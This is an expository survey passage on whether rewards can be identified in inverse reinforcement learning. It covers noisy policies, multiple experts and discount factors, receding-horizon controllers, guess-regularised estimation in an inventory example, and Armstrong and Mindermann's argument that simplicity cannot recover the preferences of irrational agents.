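Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, ask how much more an observer can learn from an agent who randomises in a known way. At each step, their agent gets a reward f(s, a) plus λ times the entropy of its choice, which measures how random the choice is. The best policy then follows a logit rule that takes the future into account:

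λ log π(a|s) = f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. An observer who knows λ and watches long enough knows the left-hand side exactly, but both f and V are unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that for any V at all, exactly one reward fits:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[V(s′)] + V(s).

With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The noisy policy gives n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n unknowns, one value for each state. A noisy policy is still far more informative than an exactly optimal one, which gives only inequalities. Two rewards that fit the same noisy policy differ only by a shaping term, averaged over the next state.

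Observing a second agent with the same reward can remove most of the remaining ambiguity about that reward, if the second agent has a different discount factor or faces different transition probabilities. Each agent supplies its own set of equations. Cao and colleagues show that the two sets together determine the reward up to a constant, unless the two environments are too alike.

The two rewards in the table illustrate this. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent with either reward moves from A to B 71 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.5, the agent that enjoys being at B moves 62 per cent of the time, but the agent that enjoys arriving moves 99 per cent of the time, because its reward is immediate and impatience hardly reduces it. The two discount factors must differ enough to tell the rewards apart. If the second were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the agents would move 71 and 73 per cent of the time,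 so a small error in either frequency would make the inference unreliable.

Changing the transition probabilities helps in this setting because f depends only on the state and the action. If the reward may also depend on the next state, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s₀) along every path, so changing the transition probabilities can't reveal them, but changing the discount factor still can.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends these results to three agents. It also shows that when the environment has a variable the agent can't influence, some rewards can't be inferred from any number of agents. For example, if an agent enjoys sunshine but can't affect the weather, its enjoyment adds the same amount to every policy, so its choice of policy doesn't reveal that enjoyment.

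A deadline can sometimes replace the second agent. In the last step before a deadline, an agent weighs only its immediate reward and a final reward. If the final reward is known and the reward for each action doesn't change over time, an observer can compare the agent's late and early choices to separate its immediate rewards from the value it places on later states. Cao and colleagues show that this fails if the agent must alternate between two groups of states, such as home and work. Adding c to every reward at home and subtracting c/γ from every reward at work then cancels out over each pair of steps.

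### How much ambiguity each kind of data leaves

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) classify data sources by which changes to the reward would be undetectable even with unlimited data. Besides policies, they consider people's comparisons between trajectories, which are records of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took.

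| What the observer sees | Undetectable changes to the reward |
|---|---|
| A noisy policy with a known noise level | potential shaping, and redistribution between next states |
| Every optimal action in every state | all of these, and any other change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Exact preferences between lotteries over full trajectories | rescaling, shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and changes to moves the agent can never reach |
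| Noisy comparisons between trajectories of any length | changes to impossible moves only |

The second row assumes that the observer sees every action the agent would accept, as in Richter's test of consumer choice. In the two-state example, such an observer would learn that B's reward is strictly higher than A's. An observer who sees only one optimal policy can't rule out that the two rewards are equal.

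The fourth row, where the agent makes mistakes, is the most informative. As with logit choice, the frequency of mistakes reveals how much the rewards differ. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

Redistribution between next states means changing the rewards for different outcomes of an action without changing their average. Suppose an action leads to a win or a loss with equal probability. The reward pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (101, −99) all average 1, so the agent's policy is the same for all three.

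An observer who only needs an optimal policy for the same environment can use any of the three pairs. But if the chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, their expected rewards become 1.8, 1 and 81. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the transition probabilities change, for any value you choose, some reward fits the original data and gives the action that expected value in the new environment. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state, so an observer can avoid it if they have good grounds for ruling that out.

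### Controllers that keep replanning

For linear systems with continuous states and actions, Kalman asked which quadratic costs make a given control law optimal. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* studies the same question for a controller that plans T steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from the state it reaches. The observer never sees the rest of each plan.

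For such a controller, the first action is a fixed matrix times the state, plus a fixed offset. If the state has n components and the action has m, the matrix and offset contain m(n + 1) numbers in total. The observer therefore can't recover more than m(n + 1) unknown parameters of the cost, however long the record is. The observer also can't recover more than Km parameters from K observed actions, since each action supplies m numbers.

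The paper's example of failure has one state variable, one action variable and three unknown parameters. The policy is a straight line, which has only a slope and an intercept, so the parameters can't all be identified. To see what goes wrong, suppose the controller plans one step ahead, its action u moves the state from x to x + u, and its cost is

½q(x + u)² + ½u² + a(x + u) + bu.

The best action is u = −(qx + a + b)/(1 + q). An observer can infer q from the slope, but only the sum a + b from the intercept. With q = 1, a controller that penalises high positions (a = 2, b = 0) and one that penalises pushing upwards (a = 0, b = 2) both choose u = −x/2 − 1.

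In this example, two different states are enough to determine the line, and further observations add no information. The paper proves that, in general, a new observation is redundant if its state lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the states already seen. Even when the observations don't identify the cost, every cost that fits them correctly predicts the controller's first action from any state on that surface. Beyond the surface, the prediction error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it.

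These predictions assume that the controller's planning horizon stays the same. In the example, planning two steps ahead changes the offset to −(3a + b)/5, so at x = 0 the first controller chooses −1.2 and the second chooses −0.4. Changing the horizon can distinguish costs that were previously indistinguishable, much as changing the discount factor does.

It also gives the observer a reason to infer a cost instead of copying the policy. In the paper's simulation, a controller with two state variables planned 10 steps ahead, and the observer saw eight of its actions. When the horizon shrank to 2, replanning with the inferred cost, though that cost was inexact, predicted the action with an average error of 0.38, compared with 1.86 for copying the old policy.

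### Choosing a reward with the help of a guess

Junca and Leiva apply the nearest-to-a-guess rule to Markov decision processes. If the observed policy isn't optimal for any allowed cost, they instead minimise

α‖c − ĉ‖² + (expected cost of the observed policy − lowest possible expected cost),

where ĉ is the guess and both expected costs use the candidate c. The second term is the suboptimality loss. The weight α expresses how much the observer trusts the guess compared with the agent's competence, and Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose it.

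The method is tested on a simulated shop that can stock up to 15 units. A unit costs 3 to order and 0.5 to hold, and sells for 15, so the best policy is to restock to 14 units. The observed manager keeps less stock, acting as if a unit cost 5 to order and 8 to hold. The observer guesses that a unit costs 4 to order and 2 to hold, and sells for 14.

| | Ordering | Holding | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
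| True costs | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Costs the manager acts on | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Observer's guess | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Estimate with α = 0.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The learned policy matches the best one except at the last five stock levels, where it orders between one and two units. That is a good result for someone who wants to run the shop. But the estimates are close to the guess, and the estimated holding cost is slightly less accurate than the guess, so much of the success probably comes from starting with a reasonable guess.

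The test also assumes that the manager is wrong about the cost of holding stock. But this manager may mind a full storeroom that much, in which case 8 is a preference that the method has treated as a mistake. The stock records would be the same in both cases.

### If the agent may not be rational

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) turns this difficulty into a general argument. It defines a planner as any function that maps a reward to a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees the policy and has to work out both the planner and the reward.

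Without restrictions on the planner, any reward fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and follow that policy regardless. For example, at least three explanations fit the agent who moves from A to B and stays:

- It prefers B and chooses well.
- It prefers A and always makes the worst possible choice.
- It has no preferences and simply goes to B.

Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state. Moving the agent to new environments doesn't necessarily help either, because the planner may behave in any way there too. They cite a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that the potential harm is large. For any policy the observer adopts on the agent's behalf, the loss under some reward is at least half of the worst possible loss.

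A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the data. Most of the paper argues that this fails too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both:

1. Anyone who has a planner and reward that fit can easily compute the policy from them. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
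2. Some absurd explanations are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a zero reward with a planner that always follows the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes, with a planner that looks no further than the current step.
3. A realistic explanation of a person is probably much more complex. It has to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts what this person will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less.
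4. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about human biases and how much people disagree over what is rational. The argument also depends on the programming language, because in a contrived language the true explanation could have the shortest program. They acknowledge this and restrict their claim to languages in which a few basic operations are short.

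Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner and a reward fit a policy, then so do the negative of that reward and a planner that reverses its sign before using it. The second program is only slightly longer than the first. So even if the true explanation of a person's behaviour were simple, simplicity couldn't show whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it.

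One reply is that apparent irrationality may be the best use of limited time and brainpower. If so, the observer could look for the reward that an agent with those limits pursues well. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they consider certainly false.

Another reply is that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, since their answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies which found that people's reports of their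 own values can change with the order of the questions.

The most practical reply is to allow only certain kinds of planner. Owain Evans and colleagues did this in 2015, inferring preferences together with specific biases such as short-sightedness. Suppose an agent at A will pay a toll of up to 9 to live at B permanently from the next step. This fits a reward of 1 per step at B with a discount factor of 0.9, but also a reward of 9 per step with a discount factor of 0.5. If the observer now offers a single step at B, the patient agent will pay up to 0.9 and the impatient one up to 4.5. The observer can therefore use the two offers to work out both how much the agent likes B and how patient it is.

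This works only if the agent discounts every further step by the same factor. An agent that gets 1 per step at B but is too excited by short visits might also pay 4.5 for one, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it gets 9 per step. Offers of two or three steps could expose this error, because a constant discount factor predicts exactly what the agent will pay for them, but a mismatch would show only that the model is wrong somewhere. To decide whether the agent overvalues short visits or enjoys them more, the observer again needs an assumption about which choices are mistakes.
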